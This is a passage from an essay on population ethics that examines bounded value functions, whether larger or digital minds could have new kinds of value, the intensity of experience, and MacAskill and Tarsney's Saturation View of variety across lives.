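For example, suppose a coin toss has determined whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10, and we don't know the result. One option adds 10 either way, so the total is equally likely to be 10 or 20. The other adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and 1 if it is worth 10, so the total is equally likely to be 11 or 21, which is clearly better. But if we apply *r*/(*r* + 1) to what we add, the first option scores about 0.91 and the second only about 0.73 on average.

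Views of this kind also need a rule for counting bad things. A *separate* view applies the limit to total goods and to total bads, then adds the results. A *joint* view subtracts bads from goods first and applies the limit to what remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a future with 5 units of goods and no bads. If we use *r*/(*r* + 1) for goods and its mirror image for bads, the separate view gives the first future 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the second 5/6, or about 0.83. The joint view gives the first 9/10 and the second 5/6, so it ranks the first higher.

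Separate views are extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose that the common-sense utopia in one solar system is halfway to the upper limit of 1, that the lower limit mirrors the upper one, and that a star system devoted to bads is at least as bad as the utopia is good. Now imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources to produce bads. The same share of today's global wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. The civilisation's goods are worth almost 1, but its bads take up the equivalent of one star system and so subtract at least 1/2. The civilisation therefore achieves less than half of the possible value.

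The exact figure depends on where the utopia falls on the scale. If it is only 1 per cent of the way to the upper limit, one star system's worth of bads takes away just 1 per cent, and 99 star systems' worth takes away half. But 99 star systems are still only about one part in 10²⁰, so changing this assumption doesn't help much unless the limit is so high that the view becomes nearly linear again.

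The lower limit also causes a problem. In a world with a million units of bads and no goods, adding a billion more units of bads lowers the value by about a millionth, while adding one unit of goods raises it by 1/2. On the separate view, adding both would therefore make the world better. Removing the lower limit avoids this but brings back non-compensation. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think this may be the least implausible bounded view.

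On a joint view, small flaws matter little, but a small difference between two futures can matter a lot. A future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them has a total value of zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star brings that future halfway to the best possible, although almost everything in it stays the same. If value has no lower limit, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can also outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best one, so the view may favour extinction.

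### Is our universe too small?

In Bostrom's argument, 10³⁸ lives a century is an enormous number. Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, restates an earlier suggestion that what our universe could support may be too little for a total utilitarian to give it much weight. People once thought that a universe might allow unlimited computation, but a current estimate for ours is about 10¹²⁰ operations. Suppose that before learning this, you thought the universe was equally likely to support 10¹²⁰ operations or 3↑↑↑3, the number in Yudkowsky's dust specks example. A total utilitarian and an egoist would then both have gladly agreed that she would give him all her money if the universe turned out to be small, and he would make her a modest payment if it turned out to be large.

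Suppose the utilitarian and the egoist are two sides of one person who is unsure which moral view is right. If they had bargained early enough, the utilitarian side would have agreed to give up its influence if the universe turned out to be small. Ours seems to be small, so Dai suggests that it may be rational to act as if they had made the deal, and to care less about filling our universe with good lives.

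This reasoning requires value to keep growing with resources. If the value of a universe is *r*/(*r* + 1), one that supports 10¹²⁰ units is so close to the limit of 1 that the utilitarian side has almost nothing to gain from the trade.

Even if value is linear, the argument faces several objections. No one made the deal, and now that we know the size of the universe, the utilitarian side would do better to keep its influence. So the argument depends on a theory of rational choice on which we should honour agreements we would have made when we knew less. The argument also doesn't show that lives in our universe are worth any less. Someone who is certain that total utilitarianism is true, and owes nothing to anyone else, should still use the available resources as well as she can. And if there is no largest possible universe, and larger ones aren't too improbable, the utilitarian side would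 have traded away its influence in *every* universe for influence in a larger one. The deal can't have been good for that side, because it would have no influence anywhere.

Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument and looks for larger amounts of value elsewhere. For instance, if we live in a simulation, we might be able to affect the much richer universe in which it runs. Dai isn't sure whether pursuing this would be a mistake like paying a stranger who promises an astronomical reward.

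Moorhouse and MacAskill mention reasoning similar to Dai's in a footnote, but one of their own arguments casts doubt on it. They consider a way of combining moral views that assumes they all agree on how much better a best feasible future is than extinction. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, someone deciding whether to do a fixed amount of good should then have given the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd and reject the method. Dai's bargain does the opposite, reducing the linear view's influence when the universe turns out to be small, but it is no easier to see why that discovery should change how much weight we give to saving a million lives.

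## Could larger minds have kinds of value that smaller minds cannot?

If value grows faster than resources within a single mind, one large mind would have more value than several small ones made from the same materials. Moore's idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts could explain why. A large mind can bring together perceptions, memories and ideas that would otherwise belong to separate minds, and some of its value might come from the combination.

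### Moore's organic unities

Moore set out the principle in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is conscious of it. He also thought that consciousness can't add much value by itself, since being conscious of something is often not especially good, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. He called such a whole "organic", meaning only that its value differs in amount from the sum of its parts' values.

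On Moore's account, the parts don't become more valuable by belonging to the whole. When someone looks at a painting, the painting is worth the same as before, and the additional value belongs to the painting and the looking together. Moore also distinguished the parts of a good thing from the means to it. The notes of a concert are part of it, while the oxygen the musicians breathe is only a means, because the same concert could take place without oxygen if the laws of nature were different. If neurons merely cause our experiences, they are like the oxygen. Adding more of them to a brain then creates an organic unity only if the experience gains new parts or combines its parts in a new way.

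An organic unity needn't contain a new kind of value. If two pleasures are worth 5 each but 12 together, the whole is an organic unity, but all 12 units might still be pleasure. A whole has a new kind of value only if it contains some good that its parts don't contain in any amount. Suppose four people attend a string quartet and each can hear only one instrument. Each hears a melody but no harmony, because harmony depends on how the notes sound together. Someone who hears all four instruments enjoys a good that the others would miss however long they listened.

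*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, and Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes several ways to resist the usual examples. Some philosophers think that a life of varied days is better than a life that repeats a single, equally good day. A critic can reply that we value variety because it prevents boredom. Another example is pleasure in someone else's suffering, which seems to make things worse even though pleasure is good. But perhaps "being pleased" is too incomplete a state to be good or bad, and only a more specific state, such as being pleased by a particular fact, has value. In that case, the bad whole has no good part, and we can still add up the values of complete states.

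Similarly, hearing the quartet play a chord might be a single experience with its own value rather than a whole made of four valuable hearings. There would then be no organic unity, but there would still be a new kind of value, since a person who can hear only one instrument can't hear the chord. So the idea that larger minds could have new kinds of value doesn't depend on Moore being right about how to add up values.

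### Intensity, complexity and new capacities

A larger mind might have more intense experiences, more complex experiences, or capacities that smaller minds lack altogether.

Greater intensity seems to add only more of the same kind of value. If a large mind feels joy a thousand times as intensely as we do, we already have some of what it has. We could count very intense joy as a separate kind, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow, but we would learn nothing from that about what larger minds can do.

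Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that a pleasure that takes up all of a mind's attention may be as intense as a pleasure can get. They suggest that a larger, "more conscious" mind could still contain a greater amount of this maximally intense experience. But if only the amount matters, we could get the same result from many small minds that each feel as much pleasure as they can.

Complexity is more promising, because combining things creates relations between them. A mind that can attend to *n* things at once can notice relations between *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them, so a mind that can attend to 40 things can compare 780 pairs. If we divide it into ten minds that can each attend to four things, they can compare only six pairs each, or 60 in total.

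Most of the relations between forty random sounds aren't worth noticing, so this doesn't show that value grows with the square of a mind's size. It is also unclear when added complexity creates a new *kind* of good. Adding a second voice to the first makes harmony possible, but going from four voices to forty may only make the harmony richer. Human minds can already hear several voices at once, so someone who thinks larger minds would have new musical goods has to describe, or at least allow for, something that forty voices make possible and four do not.

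The clearest way larger minds could have new kinds of value is by having new abilities. A mouse has no ability at all to make a promise or understand a proof, so it also lacks the goods that require these abilities, such as keeping one's word when it is difficult. Larger minds might have abilities that we lack just as completely.

However, a capacity depends on size only if no smaller mind could have it. A small computer with enough time and storage can carry out any computation that a larger one can, and mathematicians use paper to follow proofs that they couldn't hold in their heads. So a small mind may be able to reach the same conclusions as a large one, only more slowly. Still, it can't grasp the whole of a long proof at once. If understanding is valuable because it gives us the truth, the small mind may not be missing much. But if part of the value lies in seeing at once how everything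 fits together, the large mind might have something that the small one could never gain by working longer.

### Dividing up the neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. That's enough for about 430 rats, with 200 million neurons each, or about 285 million nematodes, tiny worms with 302 neurons each. It's hard to say which use of the neurons would have the most value, and people disagree even about whether a few large brains would be better than many small ones.

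If we assume that a mind's value is its size raised to some power *k*, then one mind is worth *m*^(*k* − 1) times as much as *m* equal, smaller minds together that use the same total resources. For example, one mind of 1,000 units is worth about twice as much as 1,000 minds of one unit if *k* is 1.1, and about half as much if *k* is 0.9.

| Power *k* | One mind of 1,000 units, compared with 1,000 minds of one unit | One human, compared with 430 rats | One human, compared with 285 million nematodes |
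|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 times | 0.05 times | 0.00006 times |
| 0.9 | 0.5 times | 0.55 times | 0.14 times |
| 1 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| 1.1 | 2 times | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| 2 | 1,000 times | 430 times | 285 million times |

A power *k* slightly above 1 makes little difference when we compare animals but matters more at very large scales. If *k* is 1.1, one mind of 10²⁴ units would be worth about 250 times as much as 10²⁴ minds of one unit each.

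None of these powers gives larger minds a new kind of value. If *k* is 1.1, a human is worth about 790 rats, and 800 rats are worth more than a human. The formula measures everything on one scale, and every mind has at least a little of whatever it measures. To represent a new kind of value, we would need a second number that stays at zero until a mind reaches a certain size or structure. We could add such a number even if *k* were below 1, so small minds might be the most efficient source of pleasure while only large ones could have some further good. (Whether that further good would outrank pleasure is a separate matter.)

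The number of neurons is also a poor measure of a mind's morally relevant size. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, but blind people can be just as aware as people with excellent eyesight. Doubling the neurons that handle vision might therefore add very little value. They also note that extremely simple systems seem to meet the criteria of many theories of consciousness. If one of these theories is true, and simple systems can feel pleasure, the best use of 86 billion neurons might be many systems much smaller than a human or rat brain.

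If *k* stays the same at every size, human-sized minds are never best, unless *k* is exactly 1, in which case size makes no difference. For human-sized minds to be best, value would have to grow faster than size up to about our level and more slowly after that. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, though less so if we define well-being in terms of human experience.

This gives us a reason to doubt that our own size is ideal, but not to expect the ideal size to be larger. Nobody has measured *k*, and it's hard to see how anyone could without an agreed way to compare a human's welfare with a rat's or a nematode's. In their 2025 essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill leave the answer almost completely open. They say the most valuable arrangement for the resources it uses might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or be a brief experience of bliss on a computer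 the size of a sugar cube.

### How large can one mind be?

Even if larger minds have more value per unit, physics may limit how large a single mind can get. Jupiter is about 140,000 kilometres across, so light takes about half a second to cross it, and no signal could cross a mind of that size any faster.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times faster. If a Jupiter-sized mind thought a million times faster than we do, the half second a signal takes to cross it would be like more than five days for us. Each region could have thousands of thoughts before a signal arrived from the other side, so we might do better to think of the whole as many linked minds.

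The mind could instead slow down, so that all of its parts contribute to each thought, but this makes it less efficient. Suppose a mind is made 1,000 times larger in volume, and so 10 times larger in diameter, and that its speed falls in proportion to its diameter. If the value of a thought grows with the power 1.1 of the mind's volume, each of its thoughts is worth about 2,000 times as much as a thought in one of the original minds, but it has only a tenth as many thoughts in the same time. It therefore produces about 200 times as much value as one original mind, while 1,000 original minds produce 1,000 times as much. For the larger mind to produce more value than the 1,000 smaller ones, the power would have to be greater than 4/3.

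This calculation applies only to minds large enough for the delay to matter. Light crosses a human brain in less than a billionth of a second, so a computer of that size could grow much larger before the speed of light became its main limit. Eventually, though, building another mind would probably be better than enlarging the first. Value would then grow roughly in proportion to resources at very large scales, even if it grew faster within each mind.

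The delay doesn't rule out new kinds of value in enormous minds. A single thought that took a year and drew on everything a planet-sized mind knew might contain a good that no faster mind could have. Anyone trying to maximize value might still prefer smaller minds, because they would produce more of the other goods in that year.

### How much do experiences differ in intensity?

If human experiences already differ enormously in intensity, it may be easier to believe that other minds could have experiences far beyond ours. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brought him. They also quote Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that his epilepsy sometimes brought. If he meant five seconds, each was worth about 63 million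 ordinary seconds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating.

The survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite was an attempt to measure differences like these. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson recruited 110 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He and Percy removed 13 responses that seemed to come from bots or people not taking the survey seriously, which left 97. Respondents described their most intense pleasure and pain, rated these and the second most intense of each, and said how many times more intense the first was than the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain.

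Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that it would take only about six more steps of this size to get from the mildest experience to one 100 times as intense. (Seven doublings give a factor of 128.) But the survey didn't cover the other steps, which may be much smaller. Someone whose experiences had intensities of 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would report a ratio of 2 between the top two, although the most intense was only 10 times as intense as the mildest.

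They also compared the answers with two simulated populations. Intensities followed a normal distribution in one and a lognormal distribution, where extreme values are more common, in the other. The answers fitted the lognormal population better, which is some evidence for a wide range, but these are only two of many possible distributions.

More than 85 per cent of respondents also gave a ratio larger than their own ratings on the usual 0 to 10 scale implied. For example, someone might rate two pains as 10 and 8 but say that the first was twice as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that people may squeeze a wide range of intense experiences into the top of the scale. In an earlier post, *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), Gómez-Emilsson argued that we should read pain scales logarithmically. The creators of some scales seem to agree. The entomologist Justin Schmidt said that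 one harvester ant sting equalled ten honey bee stings, and one bullet ant sting equalled ten harvester ant stings.

People may also just be inconsistent when they turn feelings into numbers. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that respondents may have exaggerated, misremembered or had trouble thinking in ratios, and they call for a larger survey. The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, paid for the survey and gave it ethical approval. The results may still be right, but other researchers need to confirm them.

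Comparing intensities between different people is harder still. APS's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* explains that a 7 out of 10 from a patient with fibromyalgia probably means much more intense pain than a 7 from a child who has scraped a knee. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk and her colleagues use magnitude matching, in which people compare the strength of one sensation with that of another, such as the brightness of a light. But *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* says much work remains. If researchers can't yet reliably compare two people's experiences, comparisons between a person and a planet-sized mind are bound to be speculative.

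Even if human experiences vary as widely as the survey suggests, that is very little evidence about larger minds. Russell, Dostoevsky and the respondents all had brains of roughly the same size. If one such brain can produce both faint contentment and overwhelming bliss, the difference must come from what the brain is doing rather than its size. Moorhouse and MacAskill may well be right to wonder what more complex and interconnected minds could feel. But the evidence supports improving the experiences of human-sized minds at least as much as it supports building larger ones.

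Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An animal can lose all of its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much in so short a time. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as our worst pains, and it might not need to be larger than a human brain, since our brains can already produce those pains.

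### Posthuman goods

Evidence about human pleasure can't tell us whether other minds could have goods that are entirely new to us. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some "posthuman" lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. He counts a person as posthuman if at least one of three general capacities (for a healthy life, for thinking and for emotion) goes far beyond what humans have now.

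A longer healthy life gives us more time for familiar goods, though it might also make room for new ones, such as a project that takes a thousand years. Thinking and emotion are more likely sources of new kinds of value. Shores (2009) summarises Bostrom's comparison of us with children, who struggle to understand what romantic love feels like. There may likewise be emotions that we can't know until we feel them.

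The comparison with a child who can't yet imagine romantic love shows that our failure to imagine a good is weak evidence against its existence. It doesn't show that any unimagined goods exist, because we know about romantic love only from people who have felt it, and we have no such reports of goods that no one has imagined. It also doesn't show that new emotions require larger minds. A six-year-old's brain is already about nine-tenths of its adult size, and what the child lacks has more to do with development and experience than with the number of neurons.

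Bostrom also has to answer people who doubt that becoming posthuman could be good for *us*. We might not remain the same people through such a large change, or we might lose the relationships, projects and ways of life we care about now. These are good reasons for a particular person to hesitate, but they don't count against the value of a posthuman life for someone who has it from the beginning.

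Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit thought it was hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives. Shulman and Bostrom reply that there are several ways for digital minds to do much better than we do.

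Most of the ways digital minds could be better off than humans don't require a new kind of value, or even a large mind. A digital mind might be cheap to run, live through thousands of years in one calendar year, or never get bored. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a very simple mind might do extremely well by wanting only that there be at least fourteen stars. Some of the examples also concern how many minds there are rather than how well off each one is. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals but then count rapid copying as a way to create them. A million copies may together have stronger claims than one human, but this doesn't make any of them better off than the human.

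The goods on philosophers' objective lists, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are more relevant to this question. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could sustain more and deeper friendships than we can, or begin life with perfect moral motivation and never do anything wrong. They also discuss Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas's view that the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many levels of smaller plans. A digital mind could pursue a plan with far more levels than any human could follow, without losing interest or getting distracted.

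These would be extraordinary lives, but they seem to contain more of the goods we already have. A plan with a thousand levels is a greater achievement than one with five, just as one with five is a greater achievement than one with two. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure what to say about theories on which a being flourishes by fulfilling its own nature. If a new mind had a nature very different from ours, its flourishing might be a good that no human could have. But such a mind needn't be larger than ours, and an octopus may already have some goods of this sort that we lack.

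### Could larger minds have a higher moral status?

A being might also matter more than we do without being any better off. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*. They cite Shelly Kagan, who thinks how much a being's interests matter depends partly on its psychological capacities. If two beings would benefit equally from a medicine, the one with higher status would have the stronger claim to it. On this view, a mind with much greater capacities than ours could have a higher status than any human.

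The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that larger minds could have kinds of value that smaller minds cannot. He thinks personhood is a threshold, and that everyone who meets it has the same moral status. On the account he finds most plausible, meeting it requires accountability for reasons, meaning the ability to act on them and answer for what one does. A person who reasons better than everyone else might deserve more admiration, but she isn't more of a person. On this view, a mind the size of Jupiter would have the same moral status as the humans who built it.

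Thresholds of this kind can seem arbitrary. If losing some of a capacity can lower a being's status, it's unclear why gaining more of it could never raise that status. Buchanan can answer that status depends on accountability, and that once someone can understand and act on reasons at all, further intelligence doesn't make her more accountable. But this leaves open whether some other capacity, one we lack, would give a being an even higher status.

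*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* argues that there are probably moral statuses higher than that of persons, and that we couldn't describe them. It assumes that moral status depends on cognitive capacities, and that beings who lack the capacities for a given status can't adequately describe what it requires. Mice can't describe what makes someone a person, so we shouldn't expect to be able to describe what would give a being a higher status than ours. The paper also concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings with a higher status.

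This is a good reply to anyone who rejects higher statuses just because nobody can say what they would be, but it is a much weaker argument that such statuses exist. We know of very few levels of moral status, and persons ranking above mice doesn't show that there is a level above persons. Personhood may be the highest level because being accountable for reasons is the last capacity that changes how others ought to treat us.

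Even if Buchanan is right, larger minds could still have new kinds of value. A person in agony and a person with a slight headache have equal moral status, but a dose of painkiller would do much more good for the first. Likewise, a planet-sized mind could have the same status as a human and still enjoy goods that no human could. And if Buchanan is wrong, a higher status would only make a mind's interests count for more, without giving it any new kind of good.

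## Does a larger world hold new kinds of value, or only more copies?

Even if minds can't gain new kinds of value by growing larger, a world might gain them from differences among its inhabitants. In a draft for Forethought, published in April 2026, William MacAskill compares two worlds with the same enormous population. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life, the best lives are only modestly better than the worst, and hardly any two people are alike in body, personality, interests or accomplishments. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in *Variety* and lives the same life. MacAskill thinks *Variety* is better.

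Almost every theory of population ethics implies the opposite, because it includes two principles. *Pareto* is the principle that one world is better than another if the same people exist in both, somebody is better off in the first, and nobody is worse off in it. *Anonymity* is the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose that Variety contains three people, standing in for trillions, with welfare of 98, 99 and 100.

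1. Raise the first two people to 100, but let all three remain as different from one another as before. By Pareto, this new world is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity also has three people at 100. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the new world.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

Forethought notes that even egalitarian theories favour Homogeneity, because everyone in it is equally well off. These theories also tend to favour repeating whichever life produces the most welfare per unit of resources, which MacAskill calls the Monoculture Problem. To avoid this problem, we have to say that a world's value depends on something besides how well off its inhabitants are.

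### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or creative insight so wonderful that we would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. In his example, this moment never happens because a civilisation instead repeats, almost endlessly, another moment that is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce. He finds this a tremendous loss. He also thinks works of art and achievements have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

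The principle of plenitude is the old idea that a world is better for containing many kinds of being. Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz all discussed versions of it, often to explain why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create so many kinds of creature instead of only the best kind. But God could create worms without making fewer angels, whereas we, as Forethought points out, would have to choose between a new sort of life and another copy of a better one. The principle may show that every worthwhile sort of life is worth creating when we give up nothing to do so, but it doesn't show that we should accept less welfare for the sake of variety.

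Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar view by thinking about boredom. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but didn't mind doing the same thing over and over, and that spent the rest of time replaying one "highly optimized experience". He thought this would lose most of what makes the future valuable. But variety alone isn't enough. In *Complex Novelty*, he describes his horror at a passage in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, where a character who has been completely engrossed in one pursuit after another now prefers to think about table legs. This character's life has had plenty of variety, so if it has gone wrong, it is because the differences between his pursuits no longer matter. A theory of the value of variety therefore has to say which differences count.

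Perhaps we prefer Variety only because variety is a means to other goods, since diverse societies learn more and repetition is boring. Or perhaps we don't know what is good, so we hedge by hoping for a world that contains many different things. Forethought grants both points, but MacAskill still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for them. Some readers reply that he can't have allowed for them fully. The example stipulates that everyone in Homogeneity is at least as well off as anyone in Variety, so the welfare figures already include any boredom. One commenter on Forethought's overview thinks we count variety twice because we can't imagine endless repetition without imagining being bored by it. If so, MacAskill would still prefer Variety on reflection even if variety had no value of its own.

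His other argument starts with a single life. If you could live for an extremely long time, you would probably choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if you were guaranteed never to get bored. Some utilitarians think we should judge an outcome by imagining that we live every life in it, one after another. On this approach, if variety is good within a life, it should also be good across lives.

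A commenter on Forethought's replies suggests a change to this case. Suppose you can have an amazing experience or a slightly less amazing one, and you don't remember having had either before. Most of us would pick the better one, even if we had already had it many times. This version is closer to Homogeneity, where nobody remembers anyone else's life. We may prefer a varied life because our memories and plans connect its parts, as they don't connect the lives of strangers.

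Elliott Thornley objects that if the same people would exist in either world, changing Homogeneity into Variety makes some of them worse off and none better off. MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for anyone in it. He adds that a strict version of the Pareto principle also rules out any independent value in art, knowledge or nature.

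*The Reified Referent* (2026) develops Thornley's objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one gets a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In the second, both get the meal. The experiences are all equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world, but if variety is valuable, the first world is better. The essay concludes that people who value variety are imagining a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the difference.

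Nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either, so the same complaint could also apply to total utilitarianism. The essay calls this puzzling, but argues that adding up welfare counts only what people really feel, while discounting a joy because it resembles someone else's brings in a relation that no one feels. A commenter replies that adding experiences, rather than combining them in some other way, is also a choice. The essay's test of restating every value in terms of what some being feels also implies that truth has no value in itself. The essay accepts this, but Ross, who thought that knowledge is good in itself, would not. The example is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already think that only experiences matter.

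### Does an exact copy add anything?

Someone might prefer Variety because they think identical lives don't count as separate. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and gives several arguments for Duplication.

If Unification were true, identical experiences would count only once, so copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, and we would have no moral reason not to do it. An infinite universe would almost certainly already contain every possible state of a human brain, so nothing we did could add any pain or pleasure to the world. Unification would also undermine science in such a universe. Suppose astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvin. This is good evidence if observers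 get that reading far more often when the temperature really is 2.7 than when it is something else. But some observers will get a reading of 3.1 by mistake, and under Unification there may be just as many experiences of the wrong reading as of the right one.

These are good reasons to think that a copy has its own experiences, but they don't settle how much value those experiences add. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises the separate question of whether two identical streams of experience are twice as valuable as one. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines that we can run a detailed computer simulation of a human life, either *N* times for one person, Alice, or once for each of *N* different people. Scanning a brain would probably cost much more than copying the resulting software, so if the two options are equally good, we should run Alice's life *N* times.

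Alice might need real friends for her life to be good, and isolated copies of Alice couldn't be those friends. Kent therefore allows for simulating a whole community, with its surroundings and many generations of history, and repeating that instead. This makes repetition seem less bleak. A galaxy filled with copies of one rich civilisation would still have poets, engineers and explorers in every copy. Someone who objects to a trillion identical moments of bliss might not mind a trillion identical civilisations, in which case they may want variety within each community rather than across the whole universe.

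If a hundred identical lives were worth only as much as one, but a hundred different lives were worth a hundred times as much, then changing the colour of one small object in each copy could, strangely, multiply their total value by a hundred. Forethought makes this point about "Answer to Job", a short story by Scott Alexander in which identical blissful people count as one person. On that view, the best future might contain an enormous number of lives that differ only in trivial details. MacAskill wants exact copies and near-copies to count in almost the same way.

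### The Saturation View

MacAskill developed his alternative with Christian Tarsney. It begins with a space of *types*, or qualitative sorts of experience. Experiences might differ in whether they involve joy or awe, sight or hearing, or in how complex they are. The more similar two types are, the closer together they lie. How good an experience is for the person who has it isn't part of its type, so two people can have the same type of experience at different levels of welfare. (The view can also rank whole lives or satisfied preferences instead of experiences.)

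Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own point in the space and to points nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A function φ that rises from 0 towards 1 and gradually levels off then turns the total intensity at each point into value. Bad experiences work in the same way, and we subtract their value from the value of the good ones:

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*)

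Here *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point *s*, *C*(*s*) is the most value available there, and μ measures the size of each region. Forethought compares the space to a colour wheel with tiny lights above it. Each experience sends current to the light above its own colour and to those beside it. The first few experiences of a given sort make that part of the wheel much brighter, but later ones add less and less brightness.

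A simplified model has only nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. Barely good lives, with welfare below 0.01, belong to the central cell and add intensity only there. Better lives belong to the other eight cells, and each spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The value of the world is the sum of φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) over all nine cells, where *x* is the intensity in a cell.

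Suppose everyone has the type in the middle of the top row, and their total welfare is 18. That cell and its five neighbours each get an intensity of 3 and so have a value of 0.75, which makes the world worth 4.5. More copies can bring the world's value closer to 6, but it never reaches 6 because three cells get no light. (A type in a corner has only three neighbours, so a world of that type stays below 4.) If we instead divide the 18 units equally between the types in the middle of the top and bottom rows, all nine cells get some light and the world is worth 5.85.

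| Total welfare | Barely good lives only | One better type (middle of the top row) | Two better types (middle of the top and bottom rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 4.50 | 5.85 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 5.45 | 7.73 |
| 600 | 0.998 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| Limit, never reached | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Variety can therefore make up for a loss of welfare. A total of 10 units split between two types is worth about 4.6, slightly more than 18 units of a single type are worth. But the model exaggerates how easy variety is to achieve, since two types are enough to approach the maximum of 9. MacAskill thinks that the real space would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that each experience should affect only a tiny part of it.

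### When would a larger world run out of new types?

On the Saturation View, a larger world can have types of experience that a smaller one can't fit, but only until the space of possible types is full. After that, more resources can produce only near-copies, which add almost nothing. If each experience covers at most one part in 10²⁴ of the space, filling it takes at least 10²⁴ experiences. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ human lives per century for our supercluster is far higher, so a civilisation of that size might well run out of new types.

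A larger world might also never come close to exhausting the types of value. One reader of Forethought's replies suggests that the number of morally distinct experiences could be around 2 to the power of the number of neurons in a brain. For a human brain, that number has about 26 billion digits. If there are that many types, and each experience covers only a correspondingly tiny share of them, greater scale would keep adding new types for as long as there were resources to use.

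New types of experience needn't bring new kinds of value. A joyful experience of the sea and a joyful experience of the mountains might be different types, but someone who thinks joy is the only good would say they have the same kind of value and measure both on one scale. One could argue that variety is itself a kind of value, which belongs to the world as a whole. But a world with just two people who differ already has some variety, so this value doesn't first appear at enormous scales.

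Size also doesn't guarantee variety. Forethought points out that a future full of joyful, highly varied human lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if most types of experience belong to minds very unlike ours. If this is right, creating a few alien kinds of mind could add more value than creating another billion human cultures.

Forethought suggests that it might take around 10³⁶ copies of something to get more than halfway to the limit on value for its type. Suppose that 10³⁶ copies of a life reach half the limit, and that value levels off in the same way as *x*/(*x* + 1). A trillion copies would then lose only about one part in 10²⁴ of their combined value. With a trillion people in each world, Homogeneity would be better than Variety if its inhabitants were better off on average by more than this amount. So if the limit is this high, the view gives Variety much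 of an advantage only when the two worlds are vastly larger.

### Enough variety against any number of barely good lives

The Saturation View also suggests where Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, goes wrong. The argument starts with a population of excellent lives. We make everyone in it slightly better off and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely good, which doesn't seem to make things worse. We then make everyone equally well off while slightly raising the average, which seems to make things better. The result is a huge population of barely good lives that seems better than the one we started with.

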